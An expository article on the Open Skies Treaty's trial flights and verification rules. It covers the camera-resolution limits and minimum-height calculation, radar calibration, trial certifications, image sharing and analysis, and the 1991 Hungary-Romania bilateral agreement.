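The trials began to include non-signatories in August 1996, when Germans trained a Finnish team over Germany. Finland, which had stayed neutral in the Cold War, became the most frequent non-signatory participant, with 14 of the 42 missions. Finnish observers flew over Britain, the United States and Russia, and German, American and Russian teams flew over Finland. Sweden, also neutral, joined in April 2000 with a flight over Britain and took part in seven missions, including one in October 2000 when Swedes flew over Russia with Finnish and Latvian observers.

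In July 1999, German, British and American observers flew in an OC-135B over Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which had been part of the Soviet Union until 1991. Baltic observers then joined the Americans for a flight over Britain. Russia did not fly over any of the three Baltic states during the trials, though Latvians joined a Russian flight over Norway in April 2001 and a Norwegian flight over Russia that September. Slovenia took part in five missions and Croatia in two. Another seven missions went to Bosnia to support the peace settlement.

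Of the eight European states in this group, Finland, Sweden, Latvia and Bosnia had joined the treaty by the time Dunay and colleagues published their book in 2004, and Croatia, Estonia, Lithuania and Slovenia had applied to join. The trials may have helped to persuade them, but most were already candidates when they were invited. The flights seem more likely to have given their officials and crews some practice before they joined.

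Germany and the United States also used the aircraft for disaster missions. In July 1997 the German Tu-154M flew two missions along the river Oder, on the border with Poland, to photograph the floods. In December 1998 an American OC-135B spent two weeks over El Salvador, Honduras and Nicaragua to record the damage Hurricane Mitch had caused that autumn. In April 2000 another American crew, with German observers, photographed Caribbean islands so that analysts could compare the images with pictures taken after a future storm. None of these missions had anything to do with arms control, and the Central American and Caribbean states were outside the treaty. The missions were useful to the hosts, though, which gave them little reason to fear the aircraft.

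## How did states check that a camera saw no more than the treaty allowed?

The host country's main protection was the treaty's limit on how sharp the pictures could be, which for cameras was a ground resolution of 30 centimetres. The host's officials needed a way to confirm that a foreign camera kept to that limit, and the visiting pilots needed to know how to stay within it during flight.

### A limit on height

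The ground detail a camera records gets coarser in proportion to the aircraft's height. Winkler and colleagues, in their paper on the trial flight over Canada in January 1992, give the resolution of an ordinary survey camera as 10 to 15 centimetres from 1,500 metres and 60 to 90 centimetres from 9,000 metres. That camera would break the treaty's resolution limit at the lower height but stay well within it at the higher one.

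The signatories therefore limited image sharpness by limiting how low an aircraft could fly. The minimum flight height, or Hmin, is the lowest height above the ground at which a given combination of camera, lens, film and filter records nothing finer than 30 centimetres. Each combination needs its own Hmin, because a finer-grained film in the same camera raises the height.

Sharper cameras have to fly higher, so they photograph a wider strip of ground but in no more detail. When states certified their aircraft in 2002, the American panoramic camera had a minimum height of 11,101 metres and the British one 854 metres, according to Dunay and colleagues. From that height the American camera covered a strip 23 kilometres wide. The British camera covered 12 kilometres, and only because it had a much wider angle of view.

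A high minimum flying height was a serious drawback, because low cloud had already kept trial crews on the ground. One remedy was to reduce the camera's sharpness. Ten countries that shared a set of sensors could do this by fitting a filter to their panoramic camera, which lowered its minimum height from at least 3,810 metres to 786.

A host that insisted on supplying the aircraft could also have exploited the 30-centimetre limit by fitting a poor camera that reached this resolution only at low altitude, where it would cover a narrow strip of ground. Decision 4 of the OSCC, printed in Tractatenblad's *Verdrag inzake het open luchtruim, met bijlagen* (2002), closes most of this loophole. The host's panoramic camera must reach 30 centimetres from 8,000 metres or higher, and its three framing cameras, which take single pictures, from between 1,000 and 2,600 metres. The decision also sets minimum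 angles of view. Hosts did not have to meet these standards until 2006.

### What 30 centimetres means

The treaty's resolution of 30 centimetres is about 60 centimetres by photographers' usual measure, because the two measures count the bars on a test target differently. Suppose the narrowest bars an analyst can tell apart are 30 centimetres wide, with white gaps of the same width between them. Under the commission's Decision 3, the resolution is the width of one bar, 30 centimetres. Photographers usually count a bar together with the gap beside it, because the bars can't be told apart without the gap, so they would give the resolution of the same picture as 60 centimetres.

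Article II of the treaty does not specify whether to measure the distance between two objects from edge to edge or from centre to centre, so both readings are possible. The bars in the example are 30 centimetres apart measured by their edges and 60 measured by their centres. The negotiators defined the radar limit more carefully. The treaty text from the Government of Canada gives it as three metres by one method of calculation, and adds that this corresponds to distinguishing two reflectors whose centres are five metres apart.

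By either definition, the limit concerns how well an image separates neighbouring objects of similar size, so a host could not rely on it to hide every object narrower than 30 centimetres. Dunay and colleagues print an aerial image of a sports field in which each pixel covers about 70 centimetres of ground. The white lines on the grass are only about 10 centimetres wide, but they are still partly visible because they contrast strongly with the plain background.

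### The Decision 3 calculation

To find a camera's minimum height, a crew flies over a calibration target at least five times with the camera running. Analysts read the film, and technicians put the readings into the formula in Decision 3:

Hmin = (1/n) × Σ [ Hi × (La / L2) × (K1 / K2)^m ]

Σ means that they work out the expression in square brackets for each pass and add the results. Dividing by n gives the average.

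| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Hmin | Minimum flight height above the ground, in metres |
| n | Number of passes over the target, at least five |
| Hi | Height of the aircraft when it photographed the target on a given pass, in metres |
| La | Agreed ground resolution, 30 centimetres |
| L2 | Ground resolution that the analysts read from the film of that pass, in centimetres |
| K1 | Agreed modulation of the target, 0.4 |
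| K2 | Modulation measured on the film of that pass |
| m | Agreed exponent, 0.45 |

Multiplying the test height by La / L2 gives the height at which the camera should resolve 30 centimetres. A camera that separates 25-centimetre bars from 1,500 metres should separate 30-centimetre bars from 1,800 metres. This assumes that resolution changes in exact proportion to height, which is not always true.

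The term with K1 and K2 corrects for contrast, measured as modulation, which runs from 0, where the bars are all the same grey, to 1, where they are perfectly black and white. Modulation equals (C − 1) / (C + 1), where C is the ratio of light from the white bars to light from the black ones. The agreed value of 0.4 corresponds to a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. Bars with stronger contrast are easier to see, so analysts using a high-contrast target would overrate the camera. In that case K2 is larger than K1, and the correction lowers the minimum height. The exponent of 0.45 came from laboratory tests on several lenses.

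Technicians measure the contrast between two large panels, one black and one white, beside the bars. The panels' darkness on the negative depends on how the laboratory developed the film as well as on how much light reached the camera. So before the flight, the laboratory exposes a strip of the same film to 21 known amounts of light. Technicians use the strip to make a curve that converts the darkness of the negative into the amount of light that reached the camera.

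Germany spray-painted its target on folding aluminium sheets. It had 19 pairs of black bars, ranging from 50 to 6.25 centimetres wide. The bars in each pair were 0.891 times as wide as those in the pair before, so the width halved every six steps. The bars nearest the treaty's 30-centimetre limit were 35.4, 31.5, 28.1 and 25.0 centimetres wide.

Ten analysts from different countries examined the original negative, lit from below, through a magnifier. Each named the narrowest pair of bars they could still separate. The organisers then dropped the highest and lowest readings and averaged the other eight.

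The observing state and the host had opposite interests in the analysts' readings. A low minimum height let the observing state fly under more cloud and take sharper pictures, and it got one if the analysts reported only wide bars. The host gained if they reported narrow ones. Dropping the highest and lowest readings left a single partisan analyst with hardly any influence, though two who agreed in advance would have a little. If eight analysts read 28.1 centimetres and two falsely claimed to see bars of 15.7, one false reading would remain and raise the minimum height by about 6 per cent.

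Now suppose that a crew makes five passes at 1,500 metres and that the measured modulation is exactly 0.4, so the contrast term equals one. The analysts' averages for the five passes give these results:

| Pass | Reading | Height for 30 centimetres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.1 cm | 1,500 × 30 / 28.1 = 1,601 m |
| 2 | 28.1 cm | 1,601 m |
| 3 | 28.1 cm | 1,601 m |
| 4 | 25.0 cm | 1,500 × 30 / 25.0 = 1,800 m |
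| 5 | 31.5 cm | 1,500 × 30 / 31.5 = 1,429 m |
| Average | | 1,607 m |

The camera's minimum height is about 1,610 metres, and at 1,500 metres it was slightly too sharp for the treaty.

### How far the result could be wrong

Neighbouring pairs of bars differ in width by about 12 per cent, so misreading the target by one step changes the calculated height for that pass by about the same proportion. In the example, reading 25.0 centimetres instead of 28.1 on one pass raises the average by 40 metres. The same mistake on all five passes raises it by almost 200 metres, to about 1,800. Contrast affects the height nearly as much. If the measured modulation were 0.5 instead of 0.4, the minimum height would fall to about 1,450 metres.

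Weather is another source of error. D. G. Armstrong warned at a 1994 conference that the formula might be inadequate because resolution also depends on haze and dust in the air. In a 1996 paper, S. P. Simmons reported that the formula predicted the resolution of American cameras well in American test data. Dunay and colleagues, who cite both, accept the formula for clear weather. Haze is worse for the host because it blurs the bars, so the analysts report a coarser resolution and the camera is given a lower minimum height, from which it will take sharper pictures on a clear day. Haze also reduces the contrast on the film, so the formula's contrast term offsets part of the error.

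A computer can read a bar target more precisely than people can. Dunay and colleagues compared the two methods on a video image that the German observation plane took from 900 metres. The tenth pair of bars was the last they could separate by eye, which gives a resolution of 17.7 centimetres. A program simulated how a camera would record a target of known size, and adjusted the simulation until it matched the real image. It calculated that each pixel covered 17.3 centimetres of ground, to within about a millimetre.

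They nevertheless recommend such a program only as a supplement. They suggest that the human method's simplicity may make it credible, because analysts from both sides can look at the same negative and judge the bars for themselves. With a program, a state that distrusted its partner would have had to trust the partner's software or write its own.

The program also measured image blur. Analysts looking at bars cannot tell a blurred image from a coarse one, but software can sometimes sharpen a blurred digital image if it contains little noise. A camera with a blurring filter could therefore pass the test at 30 centimetres and still yield finer detail once someone had scanned and processed the film. Decision 3 covers only what analysts see on the original negative. The signatories worked out the rules for film, and when digital cameras replaced it, members took until May 2010 to agree on new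 ones, according to *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime* (Spitzer, 2018).

### From the certificate to the altimeter

A certified height is measured above the ground, but pilots fly by an altimeter, which estimates height above sea level from air pressure. The Open Skies Consultative Commission took another two years to agree on rules for converting between the two, which it set out in *Decision Number Thirteen to the Treaty on Open Skies* (1994).

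For each leg of the route, the crew adds the camera's certified minimum height to the height of the highest ground directly beneath that leg. If the certified minimum is 1,607 metres and the highest hill reaches 300, the plane must fly at 1,907 metres above sea level. An altimeter reads too low in warm air, so the crew corrects for the forecast temperature. On a day 10 degrees warmer than the standard atmosphere, the crew subtracts 10/288 of the altitude, or 66 metres. Where pilots have to fly at flight levels, which assume a standard air pressure at sea level, they also correct for the actual pressure.

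Using the highest point on each leg protects the host. Over ground at sea level on the same leg, the plane would be 1,907 metres up and its pictures would have a resolution of almost 36 centimetres. But the calculation ignores higher ground to the side of the route, which an angled camera could photograph from closer range. A host that expected this to make pictures sharper than the treaty allowed could propose changing the mission plan.

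Air traffic controllers often require planes to fly at set altitudes, so the commission allowed some deviation from the calculated height. Below 8,100 metres, a crew could use the nearest permitted level above or below the calculated one, if it was within 150 metres and kept the resolution within 5 centimetres of 30. In the example, flying 150 metres too low would give a resolution of about 27 centimetres, which is acceptable. For a camera with a minimum height of 850 metres, it would give less than 25 centimetres, which is not. In practice, the signatories therefore tolerated any resolution between 25 and 35 centimetres, a wider margin than misreading one bar would produce.

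### The flight over Canada in January 1992

Canada and Hungary tried out the sensors before any of these rules existed. A Hungarian team arrived in Ottawa on 13 January 1992, while the treaty talks in Vienna were still under way. The two governments wanted to show the negotiators what each sensor could and could not do. The programme began with two days of briefings, according to Winkler and colleagues. Fourteen observers from both countries then flew the planned route in a transport plane on 15 January to find the targets by eye and practise getting clearance for restricted airspace. They passed over an air base, an army base, two nuclear power stations and a General Motors car plant.

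The next day, a crew from the Canada Centre for Remote Sensing flew the route for three hours in a Convair 580. The aircraft carried a survey camera, a radar, a low-light television camera and an ordinary colour video camera. One Hungarian observed from the cockpit, while two more and a Canadian monitored the sensors. After the last photographic run, the crew took 15 extra pictures for calibration, and the laboratory exposed spare frames to a scale of known greys, much as Decision 3 later required. Two commercial firms processed the results in less than 24 hours.

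The survey camera had a resolution of 15 centimetres, as the planners had predicted, which is at least twice as sharp as the treaty allows. Analysts could see the windscreens of cars parked at the General Motors plant and the sleepers of a railway line, and could identify the types of aircraft on an airfield. The radar had a resolution of six metres, and its images showed the same aircraft as dots, perhaps a single pixel each. The radar sometimes helped analysts notice low-contrast objects that were easy to miss in the photographs, but otherwise it added almost nothing.

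Winkler and colleagues concluded that six-metre radar resolution was too coarse for Open Skies, and thought the same of the three metres the treaty allows, though they had not flown a radar that sharp. Dunay and colleagues also list the weakness of three-metre radar as a lesson of the early trials, citing a Canadian government paper on the same flight. Both judgements of three-metre radar may well be right, but this flight could not test them because its images had a resolution of only six metres.

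Copying and sharing the data from the flight took so long that the participants wanted time set aside for it in the schedule. Countries with precise navigation equipment also had an advantage. Winkler and colleagues suggested a joint centre that would organise flights on a commercial basis for states that could not afford their own aircraft and sensors. The members never set one up, though many later borrowed or shared planes.

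### Three radars over Hungary

Radar needed a separate test because it records echoes instead of light, and black and white paint makes little difference to an echo. A synthetic-aperture radar's resolution does not depend on its height, so a minimum flight height would not limit it. The radar itself has to have a resolution no finer than three metres.

Denmark, Russia and Canada flew their three radars over Hungary in late 1992 to see whether one calibration method could work for all of them. The commission then set out such a method in Decision 7. The text in Tractatenblad describes two layouts of corner reflectors. Each reflector has three plates joined at right angles, which send a radar pulse back the way it came.

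To measure a radar's resolution, technicians set out nine equal reflectors in a square, 100 to 120 metres apart, on a flat surface such as short grass or concrete. Each reflector appears in the radar image as a bright spot. Analysts measure the width of each spot at 0.707 of its peak strength, both along the line of flight and across it, and average the results for all nine. They use the known distances between the reflectors to convert the widths into metres. They then check the result with a fuller calculation on at least one reflector. If the two results differ by more than 5 per cent, they must use the fuller method for all nine.

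The other layout tests whether the radar records strong and weak echoes in the right proportion. It is a line of at least 12 reflectors, each stronger than the last, and the strongest returns about 300,000 times as much power as the weakest. This check matters because an echo too strong for the receiver is recorded with a flattened peak, which makes its spot in the image look wider and the radar seem less sharp than it is.

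A *Disarmament Bulletin* that winter, quoted by Dunay and colleagues, called the tests "a milestone in technical cooperation". There are no published results for the individual radars to support this praise. The strongest evidence for it is that the commission, with Russia taking part, agreed on a detailed method within weeks. The members then had little occasion to use the method. A list of the sensors on Open Skies aircraft in May 2004 shows no radar in service, and Russia and the United States were still developing theirs.

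### Trial certifications

The checks take place together when an aircraft is certified. Under the treaty, a state gives at least 60 days' notice that it wants to certify an aircraft, and every other member may send up to four people, to a total of 40. The visitors examine the aircraft and its sensors on the ground. The crew then flies over the target at least five times for each combination of sensor, film and filter, at the expected minimum height, and the visitors help read the results. The certification may last no more than seven days for each aircraft.

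The signatories practised these checks several times before the treaty took effect. Other states inspected two American aircraft and a Ukrainian one, but Dunay and colleagues think the first comprehensive trial was the German certification at Köln-Wahn airfield from 16 to 22 June 1997, which followed the treaty's full rules. Twenty countries wanted to attend, and the German hosts chose the 40 observers according to the size of each country's flight quota. Four weeks before the trial, the hosts had sent out the technical documents in English and Russian.

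The organisers split the observers into three groups and took them each day to the aircraft, the target at Mendig airfield about 80 kilometres away, and the film laboratory. On two days the Tu-154M circled over the target for about five hours. The crew used three cameras, with Kodak film for high altitudes and Agfa film for low ones, and added colour filters to suit the atmospheric conditions and blurring filters to suit the altitude. At Mendig, observers checked the contrast of the painted panels with a hand-held light meter.

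The laboratory developed the film overnight in front of the observers. Ten of them then read the bars on the negatives, and ten read those on the video images. The results were satisfactory for all 24 combinations. This shows that people from many countries could carry out the procedure together and confirm the figures their hosts had worked out in advance. It is weaker evidence that they would have caught a cheat. Dunay and colleagues mention no trial in which a host deliberately presented a camera that broke the limit, so nobody knows how often the inspectors would have missed one.

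The next exercises were larger and involved several aircraft at once. In August 2000, Germany invited 250 participants and observers to Fürstenfeldbruck, near Munich, where Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Ukraine flew their planes over a target to gather data. The following year, from 30 July to 13 August, Canada, Hungary, Russia, Ukraine and Britain held a joint trial certification there. The planes made five passes with each combination of sensors at its expected minimum height. The Hungarian and Ukrainian planes also flew 15 per cent above and below it. The other three countries had already gathered data at those heights. All the sensor combinations met expectations.

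The 2001 exercise also exposed a fault that the trial at Köln-Wahn could not have revealed. The German and French targets gave minimum heights that differed by 20 per cent because their bars had different spacing. If the German target had given 1,610 metres for a camera, the French one might have given about 1,930, or about 1,340. A camera that met the limit at the lower height by one target would have recorded 25-centimetre detail by the other. Even without pilot error, that difference would use up the whole margin the signatories allowed for flying at the nearest permitted level.

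A host could therefore have made foreign cameras fly higher, or a visitor could have flown its own lower, just by choosing a different target. There is no sign that any state did so. Dunay and colleagues recommended a single standard target, but in December 2001, a few months before the first binding certifications, the commission confirmed that each state could name the target it would use.

The signatories also found that calculating a minimum height accurately took complicated steps and extensive training. Some minor rules in the commission's guidance on sensors turned out to be impracticable, and some countries' film laboratories probably could not meet its strict standards. Dunay and colleagues expected goodwill to overcome these problems. That is reasonable among partners who want a certification to succeed, but a government that wanted to reject an aircraft could have found several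 reasons to do so.

### The shared sensor pod

Belgium, Canada, France, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Spain shared a single pod of cameras, which caused problems of its own. The pod hung under the wing of a C-130 Hercules, so each country could use its own transport planes instead of buying a special aircraft. This made sense for states with few flights to make.

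Because the ten countries shared one pod, however, each had to plan its missions around the others'. After every mission, crews removed the pod and returned it to Brussels, and mounting it delayed the work that followed a flight. During a flight, operators could not reach the cameras, load more film, or detect and correct a failure. On the ground, they might have to change the film out on the airfield. Dunay and colleagues call the arrangement "less than optimal", but the ten countries kept it and took the pod through its certification in France in June 2002.

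## Who received the images, and what did they show?

In 1990 the delegations had to decide who would see the images and how sharp they could be. In Ottawa the Soviet delegation proposed that all signatories share whatever the flights recorded. It wanted "equality in acquiring and in access to information", as quoted by Dunay and colleagues. According to Clear and Block, the Soviet side warned that unless the images were shared and the sensors kept modest, Western states would use their technical lead to gather intelligence over the Warsaw Pact countries. American satellites had carried electronic image sensors since the 1970s, while most Soviet satellites still used film.

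In Budapest the American delegate, John Hawes, rejected the proposal to share images. He argued that sharing would encourage countries to improve their camouflage, which would defeat the purpose of the flights. A government that sees pictures of its own bases can learn which vehicles its camouflage nets hid from the camera.

The worry about giving images to the observed state is reasonable, but it has little bearing on giving them to other states. Russia would learn nothing from Portugal's copy of a picture of a Russian base unless Portugal passed it on. The observed state could also photograph its own bases from its own aircraft with a similar camera. The treaty gave it the images anyway, since the observing and observed states share them after every flight.

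NATO softened its position on sharing images later in 1990, during the unsuccessful effort to add aerial inspection to the CFE treaty. The delegations settled the question between Christmas 1991 and the signing three months later. Under the compromise, any member may order a copy of the images from a flight, made directly from the original, at an agreed price. The images are unclassified, but only state agencies may have them, and only for purposes consistent with the treaty.

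Trial partners shared images only with each other. Norway, for example, had as much interest in Russian forces as Germany did, but no claim to the film from the German flight across Siberia in 1995. The practice favoured the busiest participants. Germany, which took part in about 130 missions as observer, host or guest, could build the largest collection.

It also meant that no signatory could order images from a flight it had missed, so the trials never tested the arrangement that Moscow and Washington had argued over. They did not show how many governments would want the images or how long it would take to fill the orders.

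### Developing the film together

Film is easiest to tamper with between the landing and the first copy. A laboratory could develop it badly to wash out the contrast, cut out frames or substitute another roll, so each side watches the other develop the film. Under the treaty, the host must develop the film within three days of the aircraft's arrival at the airfield from which it will leave the country. Visitors who take the film home have ten days from their departure. Hungary and Romania also jointly developed film from the flights under their own agreement.

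Laboratories also use the calibration strip of known greys to find the best conditions for developing a particular film, so a strip that came out wrong would be a sign that the film had been mistreated, carelessly or deliberately.

Spitzer argues that this shared control makes the pictures harder to falsify than satellite images. When a government presents a satellite photograph as evidence, other countries have to trust its account of when and how it made the picture. With an Open Skies image, the observer and the host would have to conspire to deceive a third country, and they are often the two states least likely to do so. However, the procedure doesn't prevent the host from hiding equipment before take-off.

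### What analysts could recognise

Image analysts distinguish several levels of recognition. They may detect that something is there, identify its general type (a truck, say), identify the exact model, or describe its dimensions and parts. Dunay and colleagues reproduce a table, compiled from American sources of 1978 and 1982, of the ground resolution that each level requires. Some of its entries, in metres, are:

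| Target | Detection | General type | Exact model | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land vehicles | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Rockets and artillery | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Aircraft | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Missile sites | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Surface ships | 7.5 to 15 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Minefields | 3 to 9 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.03 |

Dunay and colleagues assume that these figures use the photographers' measure, in which case the treaty's 30 centimetres corresponds to 0.6 metres in the table. At that resolution an analyst can identify the model of an aircraft or warship, but only the general type of a land vehicle or gun.

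The table's sources do not define their measure. If they counted single bars, as the treaty does, the permitted cameras would be sharp enough to identify a particular model of tank, such as the Soviet T-72. Dunay and colleagues have good reason to read the figures differently, since the figures date from the 1950s, when analysts worked only with film. But the difference would matter to a host that hoped to hide which tanks it had stationed where.

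Analysts can also recognise more than the table suggests. Dunay and colleagues print a picture of a military depot at Tiraspol in Moldova, taken by the American commercial satellite Ikonos. Each pixel covers one metre of ground, which they equate to about two metres by the photographers' measure. According to the table, that is too coarse even to detect a vehicle, yet they recognise military trucks in the picture, some towing artillery. Knowing that the site was a depot probably helped them.

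Crews usually photographed the ground in stereo, with each frame overlapping the next by about 60 per cent. Every point then appears in at least two pictures taken from different angles, and an analyst can calculate its height from how far it shifts between them. On film at a scale of 1:100,000, this method locates an object to about 90 centimetres and measures its height to about 135 centimetres. Height helps analysts distinguish objects with similar outlines, and would expose a dummy vehicle painted on concrete. Analysts using a stereoscope could identify combat aircraft and the vehicles that carried their munitions in an American Open Skies photograph of a military airfield.

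Infrared scanners record heat, so they can show whether equipment is in use. Dunay and colleagues illustrate this with an image taken over an airport shortly before midnight. Buried heating pipes appear as bright lines, and warm power units stand beside some of the aircraft. One aircraft is much warmer than its neighbours, perhaps because it had just left a heated hangar. Analysts can also estimate how much fuel is in a storage tank. A commercial firm supplied the image, and an Open Skies scanner, limited to a resolution of 50 centimetres, might have shown less.

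Dunay and colleagues illustrate the effect of the treaty's 3-metre limit on radar resolution with a commercial radar image of the Fürstenfeldbruck airfield. The image had a resolution of 50 centimetres, and analysts could identify Transall military transports in it by their dimensions. A Transall is about 32 metres long, which is more than 60 times the resolution of that image but only about 11 times the treaty's limit. At 3 metres, analysts could probably still recognise an aircraft that large, as well as a bridge or a ship in harbour. A tank about seven metres long would fill two or three resolution widths and look much like any other bright spot. Specialists told them that a radar would need a resolution of 15 to 20 centimetres to show shapes as clearly as a photograph at 30 to 50 centimetres.

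Many military questions concern change, such as whether a garrison has grown, and answering them takes at least two sets of images. In the trials, analysts compared these mostly by eye. This was slow because a single mission could produce thousands of pictures, and the American crew that flew over Central America after Hurricane Mitch took more than 15,000.

Computer programs could line up two images and mark the pixels that differed, but they raised many false alarms because shadows move with the sun, crops grow, and tall buildings appear to lean in different directions when the aircraft takes another route. If more than half of a scene had changed, some programs marked the unchanged parts instead. Dunay and colleagues therefore recommended using the programs only to point analysts to places worth a closer look.

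### What the images were worth to different states

States without reconnaissance satellites had the most to gain. Hawes, who by 1992 was defending the treaty before the US Senate, is quoted by the Congressional Research Service as saying Open Skies would give most of its members their first opportunity to collect "this kind of hard information relevant to their security". Two years earlier he had opposed sharing the images with all members.

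To use the images, a small state also needed trained analysts with background knowledge of the site and older pictures for comparison. In 2003 the German units responsible for Open Skies had 38 full-time staff, not counting translators. Few small states could match that, though some did well in other ways. Bulgaria, for instance, bought the most advanced cameras of any member and used them for civilian mapping too.

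States wanted different things from the flights. Spitzer found in 2018 that Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg took part for the sake of cooperation and no longer flew their own missions. Countries close to Russia cared most about the images. Poland, for example, watched the Russian forces in Kaliningrad, and the Baltic states flew over the neighbouring Russian military district. France, Germany, Italy and Britain used the images to supplement their satellite imagery and valued the contact with Russian officers. These observations come from years of quota flights, but the geography was the same during the trials.

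The images added little to what the United States already knew. When senators reviewed the treaty in 1992 and 1993, some worried that the aircraft would cost more than the information was worth, and the Senate suggested flying fewer than the 42 missions allowed each year. The Bush administration told the Senate that the flights could reveal the presence of major forces, or of large construction projects that might be military, but not their detailed composition. Frank Partlow, an American brigadier general quoted by Clear and Block, thought that combining satellites, aircraft and inspectors on the ground would make it much harder for a state to gain an advantage unnoticed.

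The images were probably also useful to Washington in diplomacy. Satellite photographs are usually secret, partly because they reveal how good the satellite is. An American diplomat could show an Open Skies picture to any other member without revealing what American satellites could do, and the Russians could hardly dispute it if they had helped to develop the film. Russia stood to gain more information than the United States, because its satellites were less capable, though a note prepared for its parliament predicted only a modest increase.

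### Commercial satellites

Ikonos, the first commercial satellite with a resolution of one metre, went into orbit in September 1999, while the trials were still under way. A small state could now buy pictures of Russian bases without an aircraft, a quota or Russian consent. Within a few years the best commercial satellites had a resolution of about 60 centimetres.

Dunay and colleagues concluded in 2004 that Open Skies images compared well with satellite images and were often better. The treaty measures resolution by the width of a single bar on a calibration target, so its 30-centimetre limit can be compared directly with the size of a satellite's pixels. For the same area of ground, a photograph at that resolution has about 11 times as many pixels as a one-metre satellite image and four times as many as a 60-centimetre one. The aircraft also routinely took stereo pictures.

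The aircraft had a larger advantage in infrared, for a physical reason. The finest detail that a mirror can resolve is roughly the wavelength multiplied by the distance and divided by the mirror's diameter. Heat from objects at ordinary temperatures has a wavelength of about 10 micrometres. For a satellite 500 kilometres up with a five-metre mirror, this gives

0.00001 m × 500,000 m / 5 m = 1 m

The treaty limits infrared resolution to 50 centimetres, so a warm bar and a cold bar at that limit are one metre wide together. By this formula, an aircraft at 1,500 metres would need an opening of 1.5 centimetres to resolve them. Dunay and colleagues also estimate that a satellite would need a mirror of five metres or more, and report that no commercial satellite then offered heat images even at 10-metre resolution. But hardly any member could use the aircraft's advantage, because infrared scanners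 needed the agreement of both sides until 2006.

Satellites were about to offer sharper radar images than the treaty allowed. A German commercial radar satellite due in orbit in 2005 was to have a resolution of one metre, compared with the treaty's limit of three metres.

A buyer would care about much besides sharpness. Satellites pass over regularly and without notice, while the treaty allows only occasional flights. Anyone can also buy satellite images, and Dunay and colleagues concede that this made the rule reserving Open Skies images for state agencies look dated. Aircraft, however, can fly a chosen route.

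M. Heric, C. Lucas and C. Devine compared aircraft with commercial satellites in a 1996 journal article, three years before Ikonos was launched, so they could not use real pictures from a satellite with one-metre resolution. Dunay and colleagues cite the article when they discuss cameras mounted at an angle. These cameras can show power transformers or cables that are hidden from directly above because they are attached to a wall or under the edge of a roof, but trees and hills can block the view.

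By 2018, according to Spitzer, the best commercial satellites had caught up with the aircraft's resolution of 30 centimetres. He still saw advantages in the aircraft's ability to fly beneath cloud, their sharper heat images and the joint handling of the data. Whether these advantages justified the flights was debated again when the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2020.

### The central data bank

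On 23 October 1995 the OSCC adopted Decision 21, on a central data bank for Open Skies. Under the proposal, the Conflict Prevention Centre, part of the secretariat of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) in Vienna, would run it. The data bank was still a plan when the treaty took effect in 2002.

Dunay and colleagues explain that the members had no clear idea what the data bank should do. Another office of the OSCE secretariat already performed some of the tasks listed in Decision 21, and the states could often do the rest themselves. The members could therefore leave the decision unimplemented until experience with quota flights showed whether they needed a data bank.

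In February 2003 the commission settled for less and asked the OSCE secretariat to file and distribute information about the treaty. The secretariat was to keep the commission's documents, an archive of flight notifications, data circulated by the members and a list of experts to contact. This did not include a shared library of images, which would have been most useful to small states because they had few old pictures of their own to compare with new ones. A member that wanted images from another state's quota flight had to read the mission report and order a copy.

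## What did Hungary and Romania achieve with an agreement of their own?

Hungary and Romania signed a bilateral Open Skies agreement in Bucharest on 11 May 1991, ten months before the larger treaty. The multilateral talks had stopped a year earlier, and most delegations were waiting for the Soviet Union to change its position. The two neighbours settled most of the same questions in less than a week of meetings, partly because they set no limit on how sharp the images could be, one of the hardest issues.

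### Why the two neighbours wanted flights

Much of the ill feeling between Hungary and Romania concerned Transylvania, which passed from Hungary to Romania after the First World War and still has a large Hungarian minority. Dunay and colleagues write that the two countries' shared membership in the Warsaw Pact kept Hungary from properly raising the minority's problems for three and a half decades. This restraint weakened when the communist governments fell in 1989. In March 1990, Romanians and Hungarians fought in the streets of the Transylvanian town of Târgu Mureș, and at least five people died.

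The arms control talks of the time did little to ease Hungary's and Romania's worries about each other, because negotiators had designed the CFE treaty to balance NATO against the Warsaw Pact, and both countries belonged to the pact.

Romania suggested a bilateral Open Skies agreement soon after the Budapest round ended in May 1990. Hungary declined because it expected to host the next multilateral round and was concentrating on arranging it. Hungary accepted a second Romanian proposal in January 1991, once it was clear that the larger talks would make no progress until the Soviet position changed. Both governments also hoped that a working example would persuade the other delegations to keep negotiating.

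The Romanian delegation came to Budapest in mid-February. Each side brought a draft based on the text left over from the multilateral talks, and they finished the main body in three days. In mid-March, in Bucharest, they agreed on all eight annexes in two and a half days. The work went quickly in good part because delegations to the stalled conference had already done much of the drafting.

### The terms

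The full text is attached to a letter from the two countries' ambassadors to the United Nations, Erdős and Munteanu (1991), *Letter dated 21 May 1991*. It differs from the later treaty on several points:

| | Hungary and Romania, 1991 | Treaty on Open Skies, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Flights a state must accept | 4 a year | Up to 42 a year, depending on the state |
| Longest flight | 3 hours or 1,200 km | 660 to 6,500 km, depending on the airfield |
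| Notice of arrival | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Route disclosed before take-off | At least 16 hours | At least 24 hours |
| Sensors | Optical and video cameras | Also infrared scanners and radar |
| Limit on camera resolution | None | 30 centimetres |
| Choice of aircraft | Observing state | Observed state may insist on its own |
| Ratifications needed | 2 | 20, including all the states with large quotas |

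The negotiators based the limits on flight length on the aircraft the two air forces already had. The Romanian An-30 and the Hungarian An-26 cruised at about 400 kilometres an hour, so the three-hour limit allowed a flight of 1,200 kilometres. The aircraft had a range of 2,000 kilometres, so a Hungarian crew could enter Romania at Timișoara, near the border, complete its mission and return to Budapest without refuelling. A crew had to ask seven days ahead to borrow the host's plane, because neither country had many to spare.

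With the shorter notice periods, a host could have as little as 40 hours between the first message and the take-off, compared with at least 96 under the treaty. Hosts still had eight daylight hours to inspect the visiting aircraft, with up to ten inspectors. The negotiators wanted a visit to last no more than two days, with the inspection on the first and the flight on the second.

Because the agreement set no resolution limit, the two countries did not need calibration targets, a minimum flight height or the kind of certification that the commission in Vienna later worked out. Instead, each state could examine a new type of aircraft or sensor for up to 48 hours. They also promised to use sensors of comparable capability and to help each other obtain them, so that neither would see much more than the other. A joint commission, meeting once a year in alternate capitals, could add sensors or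 change the number of flights without a new ratification.

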